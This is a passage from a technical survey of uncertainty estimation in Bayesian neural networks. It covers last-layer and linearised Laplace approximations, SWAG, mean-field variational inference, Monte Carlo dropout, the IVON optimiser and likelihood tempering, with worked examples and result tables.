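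Last-layer Laplace did much better on a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. It lowered the network's average confidence from 90.0% to 81.3%, close to the accuracy of about 79%. The NLL fell from 0.880 to 0.759. Rebalancing made no difference because ordinary training had already left the weights close to balanced. When Pal and Rai deliberately unbalanced them, the average confidence dropped to 56.3%. They warn that a different optimiser or an architecture without normalisation layers could cause the same failure unnoticed.

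### Far from the training data

The best-developed theory of the Laplace approximation concerns inputs far from all training data. ReLU networks divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. If one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\delta$, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits are $\delta U x + c$ with fixed $U$ and $c$, so the differences between them grow in proportion to $\delta$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that for almost every input $x$ there is a class $i$ with

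$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{softmax}(f(\delta x), i) = 1$$

The only condition is that no two classes have the same row in $U$ in any region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent the overconfidence, because a growing logit divided by a constant still grows.

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian over the weights does prevent it in two-class networks. The logit is $\delta u^\top x + c$ in the final region, where $u$ depends on the weights. An uncertain weight makes the slope uncertain, and an error in the slope moves the logit by an amount proportional to $\delta$. The mean and the standard deviation of the logit therefore both grow in proportion to $\delta$, and in the averaging formula the growth cancels:

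$$\frac{\delta\, |u^\top x|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \delta^2 b}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|u^\top x|}{\sqrt{\pi b / 8}}$$

Here $\delta^2 b$ is the variance of the logit for large $\delta$. Suppose the mean is $2\delta$ and the standard deviation is $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$ the trained network's confidence is 0.88 and the averaged confidence is 0.84. At $\delta = 10$ the trained network's confidence is 1 to eight decimal places, but the averaged one is only 0.959, and it never exceeds 0.961. (The exact integral has a slightly higher limit of 0.977, the fraction of weight settings with a positive slope.)

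The limit depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so it can be far above one half. With a mean of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $2\delta$, it is 0.69. It would reach one half along a typical ray only if the standard deviation grew faster than the mean, which a Gaussian over a fixed set of weights does not cause.

The general bound for a Gaussian over the last layer, with mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, is

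$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the Gaussian is narrowest. For a Gaussian over all layers, the linearised network satisfies

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{s_{\min}(J) \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

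where $J$ is the derivative of the slope $u$ with respect to the weights and $s_{\min}(J)$ is its smallest singular value, which measures how little the slope can react to a change in the weights.

Both bounds are below 1, so the theorems rule out a confidence that converges to exactly 1. They do not guarantee a low confidence, because the bounds can be so close to 1 that they are useless. If $\lVert \mu \rVert = 5$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) = 0.01$, for example, the last-layer bound differs from 1 by about $10^{-35}$.

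They also do not require the Gaussian to resemble the posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a last-layer Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, which ignores the curvature. It also kept confidence below 1 far from the data, though its predictions near the training data lacked the structure of the Laplace version's. Lower confidence on distant inputs is therefore weak evidence that an approximation describes the posterior well.

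Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that a larger prior variance $s^2$ never raises confidence on any input. As $s^2$ goes to zero, the prediction approaches the trained network's. A very large $s^2$ would protect against overconfidence on distant inputs, but it would also make the network underconfident on ordinary ones.

### Experiments on noise and photographs

To balance these two aims, Kristiadi and colleagues chose $s^2$ using ordinary validation images and images of random noise. They minimised the NLL on the validation images minus a quarter of the entropy of the predictions on the noise images, which rewards uncertainty about noise. This affects how to interpret their results because one of the main tests also uses noise, multiplied by a large factor.

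In the two-class experiments the factor was 100. On two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart, the trained network's average confidence on the scaled noise was 98.9%. Temperature scaling lowered this only to 97.6%, while last-layer Laplace lowered it to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. But last-layer Laplace also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. On two handwritten digits from MNIST, it lowered confidence on test images from 99.9% to 79.4%. Networks very rarely confuse two digits, so 79.4% almost certainly means substantial underconfidence.

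With ten classes, the factor was 2,000 and the ideal confidence on noise is 10%. The table gives average confidence in per cent. The house-number photographs belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

| Test images | Trained network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Kronecker-factored Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network: ordinary images | 97.1 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
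| CIFAR-10 network: house numbers | 62.5 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-10 network: scaled noise | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| MNIST network: ordinary images | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
| MNIST network: scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |

Last-layer Laplace nearly eliminated the CIFAR-10 network's overconfidence but hardly affected the MNIST network's. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the variances in the MNIST network's last layer may be too small, perhaps because of its architecture or training, which would leave the bound too close to 1 to help. Letting the earlier layers vary as well lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%.

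On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the three versions reduced the average confidence from 97.1% to between 86.5% and 92.8%. Networks of this type usually classify about 95% of these images correctly, so the last-layer version was probably slightly underconfident and the all-layer versions were clearly underconfident.

The house numbers are a more realistic test than noise with pixel values far outside the valid range. Last-layer Laplace lowered the average confidence on them from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it barely improved the separation between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. Given a random image of each kind, the trained network is more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 95.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for last-layer Laplace and 94.8% for the Kronecker-factored version. The only large improvement in this percentage was on the scaled noise, where it rose from 10.9% to 100%.

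The paper also reports ECEs. Last-layer Laplace ties with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, at 3.6, and beats it on CIFAR-100, at 4.8 against 6.4. It is unclear how to interpret these values, because the trained MNIST network has an ECE of 6.7 and an average confidence of 99.2%. With the usual weighting by group size, its accuracy would be at most 94%, which is far too low for MNIST. The paper may have weighted the groups differently.

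Kristiadi and colleagues also tested deep kernel learning, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, equivalent to a Gaussian over infinitely many features, and trains it jointly with the rest of the network. For CIFAR-10, its confidence was 56.5% on the scaled noise but stayed at 97.5% on ordinary images. In another experiment, they added Laplace to networks already trained to be uncertain about noise or unrelated images. This generally improved the networks further, mostly on the distant noise.

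### Why sampled weights fit badly

Sampled Laplace has long been known to draw many networks that do not fit even the training data. Linearised Laplace mostly avoids this problem, although it adds a second approximation. Roy and colleagues set out to explain the difference.

Their explanation starts from the directions in which the curvature is zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so a network produces 500,000 logits on the training set, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has nonzero curvature in at most 500,000 directions. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights, which leaves at least 10.5 million directions where the data add no curvature and the Gaussian keeps the full prior variance $s^2$. A random draw lies about 3,200 prior standard deviations away from the trained weights, almost entirely because of these directions.

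Such a move leaves every training logit of the linearised network unchanged by construction. In the real network, this holds only for very small moves. Take $w_1 \text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ again, with both weights equal to 1 and a single training input $x = 1$. All pairs of positive weights with a product of 1 give the same output, and they form a curve. The Gaussian spreads along the line tangent to this curve at (1, 1), where one weight rises by as much as the other falls. If the prior variance is 1, a step of one standard deviation along this line gives weights of about 1.71 and 0.29. Their product is 0.5, so the network's output halves while the linearised output stays at 1.

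Across millions of such directions, these errors add up. To test this explanation, Roy and colleagues kept the number of weights fixed and increased the amount of training data, which leaves fewer directions without curvature. Sampled Laplace then fitted the data better, as expected. But more data also narrows the Gaussian in the other directions, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Roy and colleagues fix this by taking many small random steps instead of one large one. Their algorithm recomputes the curvature after each step, so that the path follows the set of weights that give the same training predictions. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single step of this process. They prove that the resulting distribution does not underfit even when one predicts with the original network, and they report a consistently better fit in their experiments. The drawback is the extra computation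 needed to recalculate the curvature at every step.

A direction with zero curvature on the training data can still change predictions on other inputs. Consider a line $w_1 x + w_2$ with one training point at $x = 1$. Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount leaves the prediction at $x = 1$ unchanged but changes it everywhere else. If the weights vary along this direction with variance 1, the prediction has variance $(x-1)^2/2$, which is 0 at the training point, 0.5 at $x = 2$ and 8 at $x = 5$. Averaging should capture this epistemic uncertainty. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes no prediction on any input, so a good posterior approximation should get no extra uncertainty from it.

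Miani, Roy and Hauberg built an approximation on this idea in *Bayes without Underfitting* (2025). It gives equal variance to all directions in weight space that leave the training predictions unchanged, and none to the rest. In a linearised network, its samples therefore fit the training data exactly as well as the trained weights do and differ only on other inputs. To avoid storing the enormous covariance matrix, the method repeatedly projects a random vector onto the allowed directions for one batch of training data after another, until the vector lies in the allowed directions for every batch. This uses less memory but more computation.

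In the one-weight example, the Gaussian extended to weights that the data exclude because the loss is not quadratic when predictions are saturated. Linearising or projecting does not fix this, since the logit was already linear in the weight. An all-layer Gaussian can therefore be too wide for two reasons, the non-quadratic loss and the network's nonlinearity in its weights, and linearisation addresses only the second.

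### A Gaussian from the path of training

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during extra training, which avoids the curvature calculation. Maddox, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). After ordinary training, they continue gradient descent on random batches with a fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the low-loss region. The average of the weights along this path becomes the centre of the Gaussian, and their scatter determines the covariance. Half of the covariance comes from the variance of each weight separately, and half from the most recent deviations from the average, which capture some correlations between weights. To make a prediction, they sample networks from the Gaussian and average their probabilities.

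Unlike a Gaussian based on the curvature at a single point, SWAG's Gaussian can reflect a steep rise in the loss some distance from the centre, because the training path turns back there. But the scatter of the weights along that path also depends on the learning rate and the batch size, neither of which appears in Bayes' rule. A higher learning rate generally widens the Gaussian even when the data and the prior stay the same.

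### Different posteriors with the same Gaussian

All versions of the Laplace approximation use information from only one point, the trained weights. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) therefore treats the method as a pragmatic local estimate and evaluates it by its predictions rather than by how faithfully it describes all plausible weights.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, state precisely what this can miss. Start with any posterior that has its highest point at $\hat{w}$. Move a fraction $\epsilon$ of its probability to a region away from $\hat{w}$, and spread it thinly enough that $\hat{w}$ remains the highest point. Near $\hat{w}$ the density shrinks by a constant factor, which does not affect the curvature of its logarithm. The Laplace approximation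 is therefore exactly the same as before, but the variance of the predicted probability changes by at least

$$\epsilon \left[(1 - \epsilon)(p_{\text{far}} - p_{\text{near}})^2 - V\right]$$

where $p_{\text{near}}$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the predicted probability under the original posterior, and $p_{\text{far}}$ is its mean in the new region.

Suppose nearly all networks under the original posterior give a class a probability of 0.99, and half of the posterior probability then moves to a broad region where networks give that class an average probability of 0.10. The correct averaged probability falls from 0.99 to 0.545, and the variance across networks rises from almost zero to about 0.2. The Laplace approximation still gives about 0.99. A better curvature matrix would not help, because the calculation never evaluates the loss in the second region. Zargarbashi and colleagues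 describe this limitation as well known and cite it as a reason for combining networks from different modes.

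## Distributions in which every weight varies independently

Variational inference also approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, but it learns the centre and the widths together by training. It therefore uses the loss at many weight settings instead of the curvature at one. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI), the most common version for neural networks, gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. It trains a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $r_j$ for each weight, so a network with 10 million weights has 20 million numbers to train.

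### The objective and the sampling step

Training brings the fitted distribution $q$ as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\right]$$

The posterior density contains the unknown constant $p(D)$, but this constant does not depend on $q$. Substituting Bayes' rule and dropping the constant leaves a loss that one can estimate:

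$$L(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average training loss of networks drawn from $q$, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. (Many papers maximise $-L(q)$ instead, under the name evidence lower bound.)

The average over $q$ has no closed form, so each training step draws one set of weights:

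$$w_j = \mu_j + r_j\, \varepsilon_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number. The step then computes the loss and its gradient with these weights, as in ordinary training. The gradient for $\mu_j$ is the gradient for $w_j$, and the gradient for $r_j$ is the same number times $\varepsilon_j$, plus the contributions from the KL term. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, describe this procedure, called Bayes by Backprop, and warn that the noise in its gradients can prevent convergence.

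The divergence is an average over $q$, so it rises sharply when $q$ includes weight settings that the posterior practically excludes, but only slightly when $q$ leaves out settings that the posterior includes. Suppose the posterior has two equal Gaussian peaks 20 standard deviations apart. A Gaussian that matches one peak and ignores the other has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of about 18, because most of its probability lies between the peaks. MFVI therefore fits one peak.

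The variational Gaussian avoids weights that the data rule out, which corrects one fault of the Laplace approximation. In the earlier one-weight example with 1,000 positive labels and a prior variance of 100, the Laplace Gaussian (centre 9.3, variance 9.7) extended to such weights. The best variational Gaussian has a centre of about 12.7 and a variance of 7.5. The likelihood of the labels is still 0.47 at a weight of 7.2, two standard deviations below that centre. Averaging over this Gaussian gives a probability of 0.9999 that the next label is positive, which matches the exact average, while the Laplace average was 0.995.

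### Two weights and ten data points

The assumption of independence matters once there is more than one weight. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that mean-field variational inference (MFVI) underestimates uncertainty in the weights but can overestimate it in the predictions. The usual textbook claim that MFVI underestimates uncertainty therefore doesn't always hold for predictions.

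They study Bayesian linear regression, where the prediction is $w \cdot x$ and the exact posterior is a Gaussian that one can write down. Take two weights with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 1, and ten training inputs, five at $(1, 1)$ and five at $(-1, -1)$. The inverse of the posterior covariance, called the precision matrix, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

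These data determine the sum of the weights well but provide no information about their difference. The posterior variance is $1/21 = 0.048$ along the direction of the data and remains at its prior value of 1 perpendicular to it.

For any Gaussian posterior, the best mean-field fit has the correct mean. Its variance $d_p$ for weight $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d_p} = \sum_q \frac{a_{pq}}{\delta_q}$$

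where $\delta_q$ is the exact posterior variance along its $q$th principal direction. The coefficient $a_{pq}$ is the square of that direction's $p$th component, and for each weight these coefficients sum to 1. The fitted variance is thus a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances, which lies close to the smaller ones. Here both coefficients are 1/2, so each weight gets a variance of $2/(21 + 1) = 0.091$. Its exact variance is the ordinary mean of 0.048 and 1, which is 0.524. In weight space the fit is clearly too narrow.

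The predictions depend on direction. The table gives the variance of $w \cdot x$ for inputs of length 1.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data | 0.048 | 0.091 | 1.91 |
| Across the data | 1 | 0.091 | 0.09 |

The same approximation is underconfident near the data and overconfident away from it. The two ratios average exactly 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that the average is also 1 across the principal directions of any Gaussian posterior. So if the approximation is too narrow in many directions, it must be much too wide in the others.

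Their main theorem concerns test inputs distributed like the training inputs. If the prior variance $s^2$ is the same for every weight, and the model is correct, the average predictive variance of MFVI on such inputs is at least that of the exact posterior. Two of their intermediate results also give the size of the excess:

$$\text{average excess} = \frac{\nu}{n s^2} \Bigl(\sum_p \Sigma_{pp} - \sum_p d_p\Bigr)$$

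Here $\nu$ is the noise variance and $\Sigma_{pp}$ is the exact variance of weight $p$. The bracket measures how much the fit underestimates the variance of the weights, and this underestimate makes the predictions at the data too uncertain. In the example, the formula gives $(1.048 - 0.182)/10 = 0.087$. The table gives the same result. The training inputs have length $\sqrt{2}$, which doubles the variances in the table, and $0.182 - 0.095 = 0.087$.

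For a Gaussian posterior, MFVI gives the same variances as the diagonal Laplace approximation, which is why diagonal Laplace also made a well-determined sum of two weights twice as variable as it should be. A classifier's posterior is not Gaussian, so the theorem does not directly cover logits. If the same pattern holds for logits, averaging with MFVI lowers confidence too much on ordinary inputs and too little on unusual ones.

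### More weights, and when sharpening helps

The excess grows with the number of weights. Suppose the inputs lie along one direction that involves all $P$ weights equally, and the exact variance is 0.048 along that direction and 1 along all the others. With $P = 1{,}024$, the harmonic mean of these variances is 0.98, so the fitted variance at the training inputs is about 20 times too large and almost the same as before any data. Odgers and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with 1,024 weights, where the mean-field prediction was nearly indistinguishable from the prior's even though the exact posterior was well concentrated.

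A possible repair is to sharpen the posterior before approximating it, by raising its density to the power $1/T$ with a temperature $T$ below 1. In this model, sharpening leaves the fitted mean unchanged and multiplies every fitted variance by $T$. With two weights, $T = 0.52$ gives the correct variance along the data, but the correct variance across the data requires $T = 11$, so no single temperature corrects both.

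Their experiments showed the same conflict. On inputs along the data, the test NLL, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, was lowest at a temperature below 1, and the best temperature was far lower with 1,024 weights than with two. At $T = 1$, averaging over the 1,024-weight fit, a poor approximation, did much worse than the MAP estimate, which involves no averaging. Setting the temperature too low did less harm than setting it too high, because with informative data the exact variance is much closer to zero than to the prior variance. On inputs at right angles to the data, the two-weight fit needed a temperature above 1, while the fitted variance with 1,024 weights was already close to the correct value of 1.

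The researchers also fitted curves as weighted sums of bump-shaped functions. With 16 functions, the mean-field fit was close to the exact posterior. With 1,024, the exact posterior hardly changed, but the mean-field uncertainty grew enormously. On several real regression datasets, they used 500 functions and looked for the temperature at which the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. For training inputs and ordinary test inputs, this temperature was below 1 by every measure of closeness they tried. For test inputs unlike the training data, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1.

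The evidence is thinner for neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on the same one-dimensional data, one with hidden layers of 16 units and the other with hidden layers of 512. The larger network had much wider uncertainty where there were data. This fits the theory, but they had no exact posterior for comparison. They present the mechanism as one more cause of the benefit from sharpening, alongside explanations based on the prior, the likelihood or data augmentation.

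### Between two clusters of data

Exact reference posteriors exist for small networks. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) used them to study inputs between two clusters of training data. Predictions from a good posterior should be confident at both clusters and less confident in the gap.

They prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot behave this way if its weights are independent Gaussians. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point $x$ on that line between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

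$$\text{Var}[f(x)] \le \text{Var}[f(x_1)] + \text{Var}[f(x_2)]$$

A similar bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If the output's standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can be at most 0.14 in the gap between them, however wide the gap. The bound holds because the weights are independent, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove it.

Most of the proof comes from the output layer. For fixed weights in the first layer, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and independence makes the variances add up:

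$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\, \text{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, a linear function of $x$, and $b$ is the output bias. Every term in the sum is convex, meaning that between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining its values there, so the sum is convex too. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and cancel the variance at the clusters but not between them. The uncertainty in the first layer needs a separate argument, so the bound is the sum of the two variances rather than the larger one.

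Foong and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior has the same limitation, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample a posterior, and the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layers are infinitely wide. The two nearly agreed, and both were much more uncertain in the gap than at the clusters, while MFVI was equally confident in both places.

In theory, adding a second hidden layer removes the limitation, because independent Gaussian weights can then approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous variance function. The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. One computes the desired mean and has a nearly fixed output weight, while the other computes the desired standard deviation and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

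Training does not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues defined the overconfidence ratio as the exact standard deviation divided by the approximate one, and computed it at 300 points on a line through both clusters. The ratio was often around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, minimising $L(q)$ destroyed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence. A ratio of 10 could matter a great deal in a classifier. If the logit has a mean of 4 and an exact standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability should be about 0.87, but an approximate standard deviation of 0.3 gives 0.98.

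Farquhar, Smith and Gal disputed in 2020 that mean-field fits are inadequate for deep networks, arguing that independence becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Foong and colleagues reply that this work used other criteria, including accuracy on classification benchmarks, whereas their own work compares predictions with those of the exact posterior. Both can be right, since a distribution may give useful predictions without being close to the posterior.

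A practical test used measurements from a ship's propulsion system, with 14 input variables. Each method started with five labelled examples and then selected 50 more, each time taking the input for which its predictive variance was highest. The table gives the final root-mean-square error. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

| Method | 1 hidden layer, chosen | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, chosen | 4 hidden layers, random |
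|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| MFVI | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty reduced the exact method's error by about two thirds. With one hidden layer, mean-field variational inference (MFVI) did far worse with examples chosen this way than with random ones, because the uncertainty-based selection never included examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four layers, it did about as well as with random examples.

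### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Practitioners normally switch it off for prediction. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, running the network several times on the same input and averaging the results. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, needs no change to training, so it can be used on any network already trained with dropout.

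Gal and Ghahramani argued that these random networks are draws from an approximate posterior. In their view, training with dropout and weight decay minimises the KL divergence from a distribution over networks with randomly deleted units to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. In one demonstration, they fitted about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated far beyond them. Standard dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both predicted implausible values, the former with confidence and the latter with large uncertainty.

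Critics' first objection is mathematical. For given trained weights, dropout can produce only a finite number of networks, and a continuous posterior gives any finite set of weight settings zero probability. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the posterior is therefore undefined. They also show that the objective can be repaired by adding a little noise to the weights or restricting them to a fine grid. In the limit, this gives a well-defined quantity that they call the quasi-KL divergence. Dropout training thus has a well-defined objective, though it doesn't minimise the distance to the posterior in the usual sense.

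A more serious problem is that dropout's uncertainty need not shrink as the dataset grows. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that duplicating the whole dataset does not change the dropout distribution if the dropout rate is fixed and the regulariser is fixed relative to the average loss. A true posterior narrows when there are a thousand times as many independent examples, even if the new ones happen to repeat the old. Tuning the dropout rate on the data helps, but doesn't guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

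The variance of a logit under dropout depends on the dropout rate and on how many units contribute to the logit, and neither measures how much evidence there is. Suppose dropout deletes each unit before the last layer with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest, so that the mean logit stays the same. If 100 units each contribute 0.04 to a logit of 4, the logit variance is 0.16. If ten units contribute 0.4 each, it is 1.6.

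Le Folgoc and colleagues similarly object that dropout always yields a distribution with many peaks, even when the true posterior has one, and that the peaks' locations come from deleting weights rather than from the data. When they fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function, dropout gave 1,024 possible functions, none of them the true one. They suggest reading dropout as a point estimate in a different model, whose prior switches weights on and off at random with probabilities that the data never update.

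In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested Monte Carlo dropout on curves with a gap in the training inputs. With 15, 50 or 150 data points, a Gaussian process and a network with sampled weights both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of the dropout predictions stayed almost constant. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts produced a more sensible pattern, because their predictions differed most where there were no data. The tests used small networks, and the researchers call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method completely.

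The main evidence for Monte Carlo dropout concerns its usefulness. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) introduces a test of whether the variance across a method's sampled networks matches their expected error. On deep image classifiers, Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which deletes individual weights instead of units, did better than the alternatives. The test does not compare the sampled networks with an exact posterior, so this result is compatible with the criticisms. It supports using dropout, checked on held-out data, as a source of varied predictions that takes little computation. It does not support the claim that dropout's variance measures the uncertainty that remains given the data.

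### Variational training of large networks

For years MFVI was too slow and unstable for large networks. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser from 2024, changed this by making it about as cheap as AdamW, a standard optimiser for large models. It keeps a running estimate $h_j$ of the curvature of the average loss for each weight and sets the variance directly:

$$r_j^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda (h_j + \delta)}$$

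Here $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is the effective sample size, which equals the number of training examples if the posterior is not sharpened. With $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, a weight with no curvature has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with a curvature of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the curvature stays the same, doubling $\lambda$ halves every variance, which is the sharpening that Odgers and colleagues analyse. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses $\lambda$ to control how varied a language model's attempts are during reinforcement learning.

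IVON's developers used it to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reported an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 75.2% and 0.066 for AdamW. They also trained versions of GPT-2, the largest of which reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW (lower is better).

Averaging may not explain all of the improvement in calibration. IVON computes its gradients at randomly perturbed weights, so its training also differs from AdamW's. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) finds that such training moves towards regions where the loss is flatter. Comparing predictions from the mean weights with predictions averaged over sampled weights from the same run separates the two effects. In one set of results from *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), averaging over eight samples reduced the calibration error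 only from 7.4 to 6.6, with accuracy almost unchanged.

The widths that IVON learns may also need correction. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) rescales each layer's uncertainty after training, by the factors that minimise the NLL on validation data. This is more flexible than using one temperature for the whole network, but like temperature scaling, it needs held-out labels. IVON can still be unstable. According to *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds in a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

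### Why wide networks need sharpening

In linear regression, MFVI gets the mean right but the variance wrong. In a network with a hidden layer, it can get the mean wrong too. Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that for certain activation functions, the best mean-field fit reverts to the prior as the network gets wider, ignoring the data. Practitioners counteract this by giving the KL term less weight, which amounts to raising the likelihood, but not the prior, to the power $1/T$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how small $T$ has to be.

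They study a linear network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $M$ units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m\, a_m \cdot x$$

The prior variance is $1/d$ for each input weight and $1/M$ for each output weight, which keeps the prior for $f(x)$ the same at every width. The exact posterior of a very wide network is then the same as in Bayesian linear regression.

Let $u$ be the vector of average coefficients that the fitted network applies to the inputs. Making $u$ nonzero moves some weights away from their prior means, which raises the weighted KL term by at least $T\sqrt{dM}\,\lVert u \rVert$. The better fit to the data lowers the loss by at most $\frac{n}{\nu} \lVert R \rVert \lVert u \rVert$, where $R$ is the least-squares solution and the inputs are scaled to have unit variance and no correlations. Both bounds are proportional to $\lVert u \rVert$, so once $T\sqrt{dM}$ is larger than $\frac{n}{\nu}\lVert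 R \rVert$, the best choice is $u = 0$ and the network predicts zero for every input. Without tempering, this happens at a finite width.

To prevent it, $T$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The variance responds only when $T$ shrinks as fast as $1/M$, because all $M$ units contribute to the variance, while the mean comes from a single unit. The table shows the limits for $T = \tau/M^c$ at one test input in the simulation, which used 40 data points. At that input, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25.

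| Temperature schedule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $c < 1/2$ | 0 | 0.5, as in the prior |
| $c = 1/2$, best $\tau$ for the mean | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| $1/2 < c < 1$ | 2.05, the least-squares prediction | 0.5 |
| $c = 1$, best $\tau$ for the variance | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| $c > 1$ | 2.05 | 0 |

No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance, because by the time the variance starts to fall, the mean has passed the correct value and reached the unregularised solution. Earlier proposals set $T$ in proportion to $1/M$, which at best gives the correct variance around an overfitted mean.

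These results hold for the best possible mean-field fit. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether gradient descent finds that fit in wide networks, what happens in nonlinear or deeper networks, and what happens when one sharpens the prior together with the likelihood.

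## Averaging networks from different modes

Each approximation so far describes the posterior around one trained network and leaves out other modes, where networks fit the training data equally well. This makes the approximation too narrow only if networks at those modes make different predictions. Some do not. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, gives a different weight setting that computes the same function.

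### An exact answer for two-layer networks

*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) tests this in small regression networks, with a prior that allows an exact calculation. The network has $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $p$ ReLU units and a linear output. The output weights have a Gaussian prior, and the hidden-layer weights can take only $J$ fixed settings $\Theta_1, \dots, \Theta_J$, which are equally probable under the prior.

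For a given hidden layer, the network is a linear regression on $p$ features, so its predictive distribution is a Gaussian whose mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$ have exact formulas. The full predictive distribution is a mixture of these Gaussians:

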